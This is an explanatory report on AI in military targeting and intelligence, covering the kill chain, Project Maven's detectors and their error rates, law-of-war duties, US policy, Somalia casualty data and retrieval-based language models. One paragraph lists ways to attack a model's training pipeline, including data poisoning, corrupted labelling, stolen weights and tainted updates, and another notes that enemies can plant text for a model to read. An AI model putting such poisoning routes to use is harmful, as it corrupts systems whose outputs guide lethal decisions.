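# AI in military intelligence and targeting, and the security of the systems behind it

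## How a target is found, checked and approved, and where AI models come in

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, checking that the choice is sound and lawful, and matching a weapon to the target. Armed forces increasingly use AI models for parts of this work, usually inside a decision support system, which is software that analyses data and makes recommendations that a person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer ones rely mainly on machine learning. A machine learning model is a program that has adjusted its own numbers until its output fits a large set of examples supplied by developers.

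The United States began working in earnest on AI for targeting in 2017 with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply image recognition to drone footage and other surveillance. Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and British forces now use AI in targeting too, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has switched it on. A decision support system can cause harm only through people who act on its output, so it matters how far they can check that output before acting and who could have tampered with it before it reached them.

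### One warehouse, from first photograph to damage assessment

The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. For a target that may move, such as a mobile launcher, American forces learn six steps: find, fix (pin down the position), track, target (pick a weapon and get permission), engage and assess. The process is mostly slower for buildings. An older edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff targeting doctrine separates "deliberate targeting", for planned targets, from "dynamic targeting", for targets of opportunity. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the whole targeting cycle into six phases: objectives, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment.

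Suppose an enemy army has started storing rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a port town, and a furniture dealer still rents half the building.

The first step is to collect intelligence. Satellites and drones photograph the port, antennas pick up phone calls, and perhaps an informant mentions night deliveries. Officers used to decide for themselves where to point each sensor, and analysts had time to watch only part of the footage. Software can now suggest where to look. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the American data company Palantir that pools satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data. Palantir says the platform alerts users when a condition they have set is met. In this case, the condition might be several lorries at one address after midnight.

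An analyst would once have gone through the photographs day by day, noticed the lorries and compared them with the phone calls. An image model can now count lorries in every frame, a language model (a model trained on text, which can summarise and answer questions) can condense the calls, and other software can put both on one map. Concluding that many lorries at night mean rockets is still an inference, whether a person or software makes it, because furniture dealers also have lorries.

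The warehouse then goes into a target database. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on target development provides for an electronic target folder, which holds the location, the pictures, the building's supposed function and the reasons it is thought to matter. Software is taking on some of this work too. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text and reported, in an article carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that it describes AI closing gaps in the intelligence and automating the flow of data. From this point on, most people in the process read the folder and not the photographs, so any mistake in the folder is passed on to them.

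Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Analysts check whether the target folder identifies the building correctly and how old the newest picture is. Validation is a separate step, in which staff ask whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) doctrine, the newest edition the public can read, also covers how target lists relate to the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. Under the 2026 revision, AI may compare data from several platforms to corroborate it. Several targeting experts hope for further checks, such as an automatic comparison with public maps, which might show a furniture shop where the folder shows a depot. This could catch real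 errors, but it would help less than it appears to if the map and the folder had both copied the same old record.

A military lawyer next reads the file and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. Specialists used to calculate that estimate from the weapon's effects, the building's construction and the number of people likely to be inside at a given hour. RUSI lists collateral damage estimates among the tasks that AI-enabled tools now support. The lawyer advises a commander, who makes the decision. The more civilian harm the staff expect, the more senior that commander generally has to be.

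Staff officers used to bring the commander an ordered list of targets and a plan or two for attacking them. Software can now generate, test and rank such plans, and pair each target with an aircraft and a bomb. At present a human initiates each action, but the 2026 doctrine looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

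Planners then choose an aim point, a fuse and a time, such as three in the morning, when the showroom is empty, and a crew drops the bomb. Analysts compare pictures taken before and after the strike, looking first for physical damage and then for signs that the place still works as a depot. A model can make the physical comparison quickly. Neither a model nor an analyst can count bodies under a fallen roof from the air, so analysts may well record a strike on the wrong building as a success.

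RUSI describes many small tools in this sequence, each with its own degree of automation, and stresses that no algorithm takes in raw data and puts out a finished, approved target.

### Four functions that go by one name

News reports tend to call all of these tools "AI targeting". Vendors encourage this by bundling image models, text models and a chat-style query box into single products such as MetaConstellation. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another, and for targeting it helps to distinguish four functions.

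| Function | What goes in | What comes out | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in images | Photographs, video, radar images | Boxes around objects, each with a label and a score | A water tanker with the label "rocket launcher" |
| Summarising text | Intercepts, field reports, social-media posts | A summary, an answer or a draft | A fluent sentence that no source supports |
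| Scoring people or places | Phone contacts, movements, ownership records, past reports | A number for each person or building | A high score for a man who bought a fighter's old phone |
| Ranking targets | A target list, the commander's priorities, available weapons | The same list in order, often with a weapon beside each entry | A school near the top because nobody took it off the list |

A reviewer can look at the image to see whether the box contains a lorry, and can check a summary against the documents if there is time to read them. A score for a person is much harder to check, because no single record shows that someone is a "member of an armed group". Ranking software typically orders the entries on a list without checking whether each one belongs there.

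The functions also use each other's output. Lorry counts from the image model may raise the warehouse's score as a logistics site, and that score may move the warehouse up to seventh place in the next day's list. An officer who sees only the rank cannot tell that it began with lorry counts.

### What a confidence score means

Image models give each box they draw around an object a score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 on a box labelled "lorry" reflects how strongly the pixels match the patterns the model learned for lorries. It can be read as a probability only if someone has checked the model's scores against results. Developers call a model calibrated when about nine in ten of the boxes it scores at 0.9 turn out to be right. Neural networks often give scores that are too high, and a model that is well calibrated on desert footage may be poorly calibrated on footage of a port in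 winter.

Even a well-calibrated score of 0.9 is only the probability that the label is correct. It doesn't show whether the lorry carries rockets, whether an attack on it would be lawful, or how old the picture is. A sharp photograph from three years ago can score as high as one from this morning.

The rarity of real targets matters too. A false positive is a person or object that a system wrongly marks as a target, and precision is the share of those marked as targets who really are targets. Imagine a model that catches 90 per cent of rocket depots and wrongly marks 1 per cent of all other buildings. On a test set of 1,000 depots and 1,000 other buildings it marks 900 depots and 10 others, a precision of 900/910, or about 99 per cent. Now run it over a town of 10,000 buildings, 20 of which are depots:

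- Depots marked: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- Other buildings marked: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100
- Precision: 18 / (18 + 100) ≈ 15 per cent

The model is the same in both cases, but in the town roughly 85 of every 100 buildings it marks are false positives, because there are so many ordinary buildings it could mark by mistake. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any search for something rare. A claim that a targeting system is "99 per cent accurate" therefore means little unless the reader also knows what share of the test cases were real targets.

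### The duty to verify

The fullest statement of the law that the military lawyer applies to the warehouse is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the core of the duties below as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building becomes a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The warehouse is a military objective because it holds rockets, and it would not be one if it held only furniture.

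Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty contains no formula for weighing one against the other. A model can estimate how many people sleep in the flats next to a target, but deciding whether that number is excessive is a value judgement.

Precaution is the duty that bears most directly on software. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. Striking at three in the morning, when the showroom is empty, is one such precaution.

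States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. Better AI tools arguably raise this standard, because a check against a public map is hard to call infeasible if it takes one second. But a staff that receives hundreds of machine-made proposals a day has less time for each, and may come to treat a high score as verification. (Following a machine's advice when it is wrong is called automation bias.) Commanders often choose the tempo themselves, and arguably a self-imposed rush should not lower the standard. That argument seems right where waiting does little harm, as with a warehouse, but it is weaker for a launcher about to fire.

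### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The best-known American policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The January 2023 text calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and a legal review. Autonomous weapons, with some exceptions such as defences against incoming missiles, also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

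Two passages in the directive suggest different answers about whether any of this applies to software that only recommends. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapon systems to include those that cue potential targets to operators or prioritise selected targets, so long as the operator decides what to engage. But it does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary, which has long defined it as, roughly, one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to function.

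On the most natural reading, the directive covers ranking software inside a drone's fire-control system, but probably not the same software on a headquarters server, where its list may lead to an air strike, an artillery barrage or nothing. A lawyer could argue that the server counts as "related equipment", but that looks like a stretch for a platform shared by every weapon in the theatre. Even if that argument succeeded, it would have limited effect, because the directive exempts purely semi-autonomous weapon systems from senior review. The directive does not apply to the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

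*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, raises a similar concern. AI already advises on parts of the kill chain before and after anyone aims a weapon, and definitions centred on the weapon fit these uses poorly.

The directive's text may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, raising concerns about a rapid rewrite and asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Another clause of the memorandum may matter more for advisory software, because it orders a governance policy for AI across national security systems, whether or not they are part of a weapon.

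Existing guidance for such software is less strict. A 2021 Pentagon memo lists six tenets of "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although one would expect these officials to know. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

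### The life of a model

Monitoring matters because a model needs updating as conditions change. To build a model that finds lorries, developers first collect footage, ideally from the places and seasons in which it will be used. People then draw a box around each lorry and label it, and the model will reproduce any mistakes they make consistently. In training, a program runs the labelled images through the model many times, compares the output with the labels and adjusts the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Testers then try the model on images not used in training. Once fielded, it runs on live feeds, and its users may know little about the conditions in which it was tested. When the enemy repaints the lorries or snow falls, developers collect new footage and issue an update. The update can introduce new errors along with improvements, so it also needs testing. The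 training pipeline is the data, labelling, software, computers and people that produce a model and its updates.

Each stage of a model's development and use gives an attacker a different opening. During data collection, an enemy can leave doctored material where developers will gather it, a form of data poisoning. A bribed or careless labeller can mark launchers as buses. Someone who gets into the training computers can alter the software, or copy the weights and study the model. An intruder who learns what the test images contain can build in a flaw that the test will miss. In the field, decoys and false signals can cause errors in a model that nobody has tampered with, and an attack on its data centre or network can stop it working. An update is perhaps the most efficient opening, since one corrupted file reaches every unit that installs it.

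## Project Maven's image recognition in Iraq, Syria and Somalia

Project Maven put image recognition models to use in a war within eight months of its founding. Watching the video from one drone that films a town around the clock takes three people working eight-hour shifts. By 2017 the United States was flying many such drones over Iraq and Syria against the Islamic State group, and it had too few analysts to watch all the footage. Most of it showed nothing of interest, so analysts could easily miss the few seconds that mattered.

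Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, wanted software to do the initial analysis of intelligence. In Afghanistan, a few months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, he had worked from Excel tables of al-Qaeda targets and PowerPoint diagrams of who knew whom. A decade later he helped bring in Palantir's data platform, which showed at one point that American forces had raided the same place at least 20 times. Once he was at the Pentagon, a colleague paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. Cukor ran it day to day until late 2021.

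Much of this history comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, notes that the programme has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Manson relied on hundreds of interviews, and Kraus suggests that military leaders may sometimes have given her a curated view. Her accounts of early failures are probably the most reliable parts, since the people who built Maven had little reason to invent them.

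### From Google to Palantir

Robert Work wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017. Drew Cukor's team enlisted Google, Microsoft and several startups, including Clarifai, a New York company whose software had identified wedding cakes in photographs.

Google's role in Maven became public in 2018, and its employees protested. Their letter had over 3,000 signatures according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, and more than 4,000 according to Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026). Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. Maven kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

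Google and Palantir did different jobs on Maven, although accounts often say that Palantir took over from Google. Google supplied models that recognise objects, and Palantir built the interface that displays the results. Early users had fed Maven's detections into whatever video viewer they already had. In 2018 Cukor began working with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and others on a dedicated platform. Palantir's prototype largely won and became the Maven Smart System. Manson told Democracy Now! that the models come from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others. A wrong label on a Palantir screen may well be another company's error.

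By the end of 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that can deploy quickly anywhere in the world, started an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. According to MeriTalk, software searched wide-area imagery for possible targets and passed them digitally to a unit that could fire on them. Maven also began training models on satellite photographs that year, partly because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones.

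After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps had a real enemy with large numbers of vehicles to find. The corps sent the Ukrainians "points of interest", typically with an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The US government avoided the word "targets" because it did not want to be considered a party to the war. According to Kraus, the corps passed on 70 of these points on some days and 267 on its busiest. In one case Manson describes, the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans pointed it out.

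Meanwhile, the Pentagon was dividing up the programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, took over much of it. Other parts were to go to the Chief Digital and AI Office, but *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported in October 2022 that the move had stalled because Congress had not passed a full budget.

### How a detector draws a box

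Project Maven's main models are detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image. They give each box a score and a label from a fixed list of classes, such as "person" or "vehicle". Training penalises a detector for misplacing a box as well as for choosing the wrong class. A detector's box commonly counts as a match if its overlap with a box drawn by a person is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

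The network may propose hundreds of boxes per frame of new footage. The software deletes near-duplicates around the same object, then shows only the boxes that score above a threshold the operators or developers choose. Suppose an hour of footage contains 100 vehicles. The numbers below are invented, and the model is the same in every row.

| Score threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False positives | Precision |
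|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 210 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 finds 50 more vehicles but also produces 200 more false boxes. Troops on a raid may accept the false boxes, because a vehicle they miss could be full of gunmen. Someone compiling a list of bombing targets should be much less willing to accept them. Only a better model or better pictures can reduce missed vehicles and false boxes at the same time.

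The published figures for Maven's early models are poor. Kraus reports that more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong. Manson's book also gives a "detection accuracy" below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, for the first generation of models in new terrain and uncertain conditions. The published summaries don't define the term, which could mean that the models found fewer than 30 of every 100 objects or that fewer than 30 of every 100 boxes were right. The difference matters because a model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. The model in the top row of the table, for example, has a precision of 30 per cent, meaning that 30 of every 100 boxes are right, but still finds nine in ten vehicles.

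The classes a model is built to recognize matter as much as its test score. Manson told Democracy Now! that the original aim was to tell men, women and children apart. Experienced drone screeners could distinguish a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithms could not, sometimes because the object was as little as three pixels across. In one early case Microsoft reduced the classes to two, people and vehicles. Using fewer classes tends to improve a model's test results because there are fewer ways to be wrong. However, a box labelled "person" does not show whether the person is a fighter, which the law of distinction requires an attacker to establish.

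### Why detectors go stale

A detector relies on patterns in pixels, many of which come from the setting as much as from the object. A model trained on desert footage may recognize a vehicle as a dark rectangle with a sharp shadow on pale ground. Snow, wet soil or an overcast sky can remove that pattern. A warm engine may look brighter than the rest of the vehicle on an infrared camera, and the vehicle covers fewer pixels when the drone flies higher. Opponents also change their habits once they know they are on camera, for instance by switching to motorbikes or parking under trees.

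A detector's confidence scores are an unreliable warning that it is misidentifying objects. It can label a rock as a car with a score of 0.9 because its training images contained no rock of that shape and a car is the closest match it has learned. Usually the only way to find such errors is for people to check a sample of the boxes it draws on current footage. They can then label new frames and retrain the model.

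Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, told a conference on 21 August 2024 that the corps tests the algorithms every 90 days, makes changes and asks about retooling them, according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. His remarks are the source of the best-known figure for how often the models need retraining, though a Reuters column of October 2026 overstates them as a need to retrain every 90 days. In sessions called "1,000 decisions an hour", people stand over the analysts while the system labels an object a tank and the analyst agrees or disagrees. The results give a new baseline to compare with earlier ones, going back to 2020. Cogbill said that the system had improved each time but that "we can never take that for granted", and he gave the Maven Smart System a grade of C.

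It is unclear whether the 90-day cycle still holds, and no newer interval appears to be public. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes later plans for a faster process, in which soldiers and developers could adjust models in the field and a pipeline would fill gaps "very rapidly". GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, which summarises an interview with Manson, reports that algorithms trained in one environment still fail in another.

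### The strike at Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, targeting Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, home from a day's work at an olive press.

Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. "I was just trying to escape death," Barakat told NPR. He lost his right arm and some use of his left hand, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died.

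The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only seven years later, in Manson's book. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, grades the evidence as press reporting only. Shabibi's account doesn't include the label or score the software gave the vehicle, or what else the commander knew when he ordered the attack.

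If the account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. People then mistakenly decided that a vehicle near the raid was a threat, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented that mistake. But the software does seem to have affected the outcome, because without it the troops might not have noticed the three men at all. If the vehicle had carried gunmen, Maven's backers could have credited the same detection with saving a life.

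### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a version of the same article published by the monitoring group Airwars, reports that developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. The special forces nevertheless found the software useless and disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

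In November 2026 Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

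Shabibi names other possible causes of the increase and doesn't claim that Maven caused it. He writes that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used it. He claims more firmly that no evidence supports the promise that AI would reduce harm.

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. Before Maven, there were 0.39 recorded civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from a higher toll per strike. Maven was partly meant to find more targets faster, so it could in principle have contributed to those 35 deaths even if all its detections were correct.

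But a policy change better explains the number of strikes. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change made "a huge difference". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

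The number of strikes in Somalia seems to depend far more on who is president than on what software the analysts have. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four, 51 in Biden's four and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Maven improved and spread through the armed forces under Biden, yet strikes fell by about three quarters.

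The looser rules also complicate Shabibi's comparison, because they applied for only about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived. A fairer test would compare just those months with the period after Maven's arrival, but those nine months had very few strikes.

The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true rate of harm had not changed, a gap at least that wide would still appear roughly one time in four. Single events also have a large effect on counts this small. Defense One (2019) describes a joint American and Somali raid on the village of Bariire in August 2017 that killed ten civilians. If Airwars included it, that raid accounts for 40 per cent of the earlier deaths. A drone strike on Illimey allegedly killed five more in early December 2017, almost exactly on the date that divides the two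 periods. Deaths rose 3.2-fold in Shabibi's comparison, but moving those five to the other period would make the rise either 2.5-fold or 4.2-fold, depending on where they are counted now.

The result depends heavily on the starting date, and a longer baseline reverses it. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an earlier Airwars count that includes ground operations. It lists 67 actions and 59 to 157 alleged civilian deaths under Bush and Obama, and 276 actions and 134 to 174 alleged deaths in Trump's first term. That is at least about 0.9 deaths per action before Trump and at most about 0.6 under him. The lower rate doesn't show that Maven reduced civilian deaths, because the older records are probably less complete and Maven arrived eleven months into Trump's term.

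Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167 when counting only cases that Airwars grades as fair or the US has confirmed, and at 244 to 407 when counting every local allegation. The two minimums in Shabibi's comparison total 104 deaths in four years, more than the lower estimate of 91 for the whole campaign, so they probably include some weaker allegations. A UN analysis quoted in a press report archived by News Sniffer found 14 "US supported" air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, while Airwars lists 64 alleged American strikes for nearly the same period. The UN blamed Kenyan forces for most of the civilian casualties it recorded.

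The military's own casualty figures are no better as a check. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 US Africa Command still acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids, although its internal documents listed seven reports of civilian harm in the first half of 2019.

It is also unclear how many of the 153 later strikes involved Maven. Operators disconnected it at first, and the published accounts don't specify how long it stayed off. Civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, according to Shabibi's data, but this is weak evidence that Maven caused the rise. The data are somewhat better evidence against the idea that Maven greatly reduced civilian deaths, though such an effect might have appeared under stricter rules.

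### What Maven's defenders reply

Palantir responded to Airwars and The Intercept with a general statement that its "superior technology" is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny's summary includes no reply from Palantir about the Somalia figures. According to the summary, the article includes no response from the Pentagon.

Some people who worked on Maven argue that such software can prevent mistaken attacks. The US military did not use Maven in the August 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, and one team member blamed Google's resistance for delaying software that he believed would have saved them. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot".

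Detectors can notice people whom tired observers miss, as one did in the bushes in Somalia, and in Kabul a detector might have spotted the children near the car. But the Americans had already seen the car. They mistook an aid worker for a bomber, and labeling objects "vehicle" or "person" would not have corrected that mistake. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives and "don't really specify how".

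Better records of individual strikes would help settle the argument, but they are hard to get even for recent cases. On 2 February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. An American official named Moore, quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, had said that the military was using computer vision during that period "to identify where there might be threats". When Airwars and The Independent asked about this strike, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process".

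## Language models in intelligence analysis in the United States and China

Much of what intelligence analysts have to get through besides video is text: informants' reports, transcripts of phone calls, embassy cables, news articles and other agencies' assessments. Analysts used to search this material by keyword and read what came up. A language model can now draft an answer from the reports a search system finds. *AI and expertise*, a CIA journal article by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as something decision-makers delegate because they cannot watch enemy missile sites themselves. An analyst who asks a model for a summary delegates part of that work again, and perhaps nobody reads all the reports.

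### From a question to a cited answer

A language model on its own writes from patterns in its training text, which won't include last night's intercepts. Engineers therefore connect it to a search system, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* lists this arrangement among the technologies the Pentagon is adopting.

Take the warehouse in the port town again, and an analyst who types: "Does anyone store rockets in the warehouse on Harbour Road?"

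To index the reports, software cuts every one in the store into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, long before the analyst asks a question. A smaller model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The index keeps each vector with its passage, the report's number and date, and a list of who may read it.

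For retrieval, the same small model converts the question into a vector *q*, and the software compares it with the vector *p* of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against a passage about night deliveries at (0.6, 0.8), and 0 against one about fishing quotas at (−0.6, 0.8). The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, often ten or twenty, and leaves out any that the analyst is not allowed to read. Many systems add a keyword search, because vectors are poor at matching names and serial numbers.

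In the drafting step, a program combines the question, the chosen passages and an instruction such as "answer only from these passages" into one text. The language model extends that text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing among likely continuations. The instruction makes invented statements rarer, but the system doesn't check the finished sentences against the passages unless developers add a separate step to do so.

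The system adds citations last. Either the model writes a passage number after each sentence, or another program looks for the closest passage afterwards. The analyst can click the number to read the report, which makes the answer much easier to check than one from a model without a search system. However, a citation can still point to a report that doesn't support the sentence.

### Where errors enter

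Suppose a land registry report names the furniture dealer as a tenant but calls the building "the former cannery, plot 114". The search scores the report just below the cutoff, so the language model never receives it. The model's draft will read just as smoothly without it, and may even include a claim that no reporting contradicts the rocket theory. To use invented figures, if a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each relevant report, independently of the others, and the question depends on five reports, the chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Keyword searches miss reports too, but an analyst who has scrolled through the results herself has some idea of how limited they were.

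Another common error is a sentence that its source doesn't support. For example, a draft might cite a report for the claim that lorries delivered rockets on 4 May, when the report only gives the number of lorries. An analyst who opens the report will find the right address and date, and may not check further. Even if 98 per cent of sentences are supported, a brief of twenty sentences has about a one in three chance of containing at least one that isn't.

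Summaries can easily lose expressions of doubt. An informant's report might read, "A driver of unknown reliability heard that the building may hold rockets." In a summary this can become "Reporting indicates that the building holds rockets", and a summary of that summary may say only that the building holds rockets. Daniel Suitor, a former targeting analyst who now works for an AI vendor, describes a related problem in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*. When an analyst pastes only the body of a report into an AI system, the model doesn't receive the rest of what it needs, and her reviewer doesn't know what she left out. Suitor wants each product to carry its source details, its stated confidence and a record of which AI suggestions the analyst accepted. His company sells to this market, but the problem he describes is real.

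Repetition can also make one wrong record look confirmed. For example, the driver's rumour might enter the store as an informant's report, which an allied service then summarises. A daily bulletin quotes the ally, and a clerk copies the bulletin into the building's database entry. The search returns all four passages, and the model writes that "multiple sources" report rockets. If the analyst initially put the chance that the warehouse held rockets at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), and such a report is four times as likely if the rockets are there as if they are not, one report raises the chance to 31 per cent (4 to 9). Four independent reports would raise it to 97 per cent (256 to 9), and the analyst may well reason as if she had four, although all the passages come from one report.

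American agencies made this kind of mistake without any language model before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories rested mainly on one defector, codenamed Curveball, with apparent support from a few other sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had already declared one of those others a fabricator, but nobody attached the warning to his original report, and analysts went on using it. Software could help here by tracing copied passages to their common origin, provided that each copy still carries the number of the report it came from. (An enemy can also plant text for a model to find.)

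### What tests have measured

No American or Chinese agency appears to have published error rates from testing language models on intelligence reports. The closest public work comes from cybersecurity. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) had three models extract facts, such as who was behind an attack, from 350 reports on hacking groups. The models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length. They also answered repeated questions inconsistently and were overconfident, and extra training on examples only partly helped.

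Lawyers use retrieval much as analysts do. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools that search and cite case law. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support the answer, between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a cautious finding about the people in a study into a general claim. Their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalisations, and asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse.

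These tests used models that are now well out of date, and current ones probably do better. None of the tests used secret reports, which are often fragmentary and sometimes deliberately false. The results are good evidence that commercial tools make these errors, but weak evidence of how often the errors occur at the CIA. A useful test would not be hard to design. Testers could add known reports to an old archive, ask questions whose answers depend on those reports, and count the reports the system missed and the sentences its citations did not support. Agencies may well have run such tests in secret.

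### What American agencies say they do

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Project Maven, sends out some products that no person has handled. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported in June 2025 that these carry a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. A grid shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or both. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed this information so they could ask further questions. It isn't clear who could answer them if no analyst has looked at the image.

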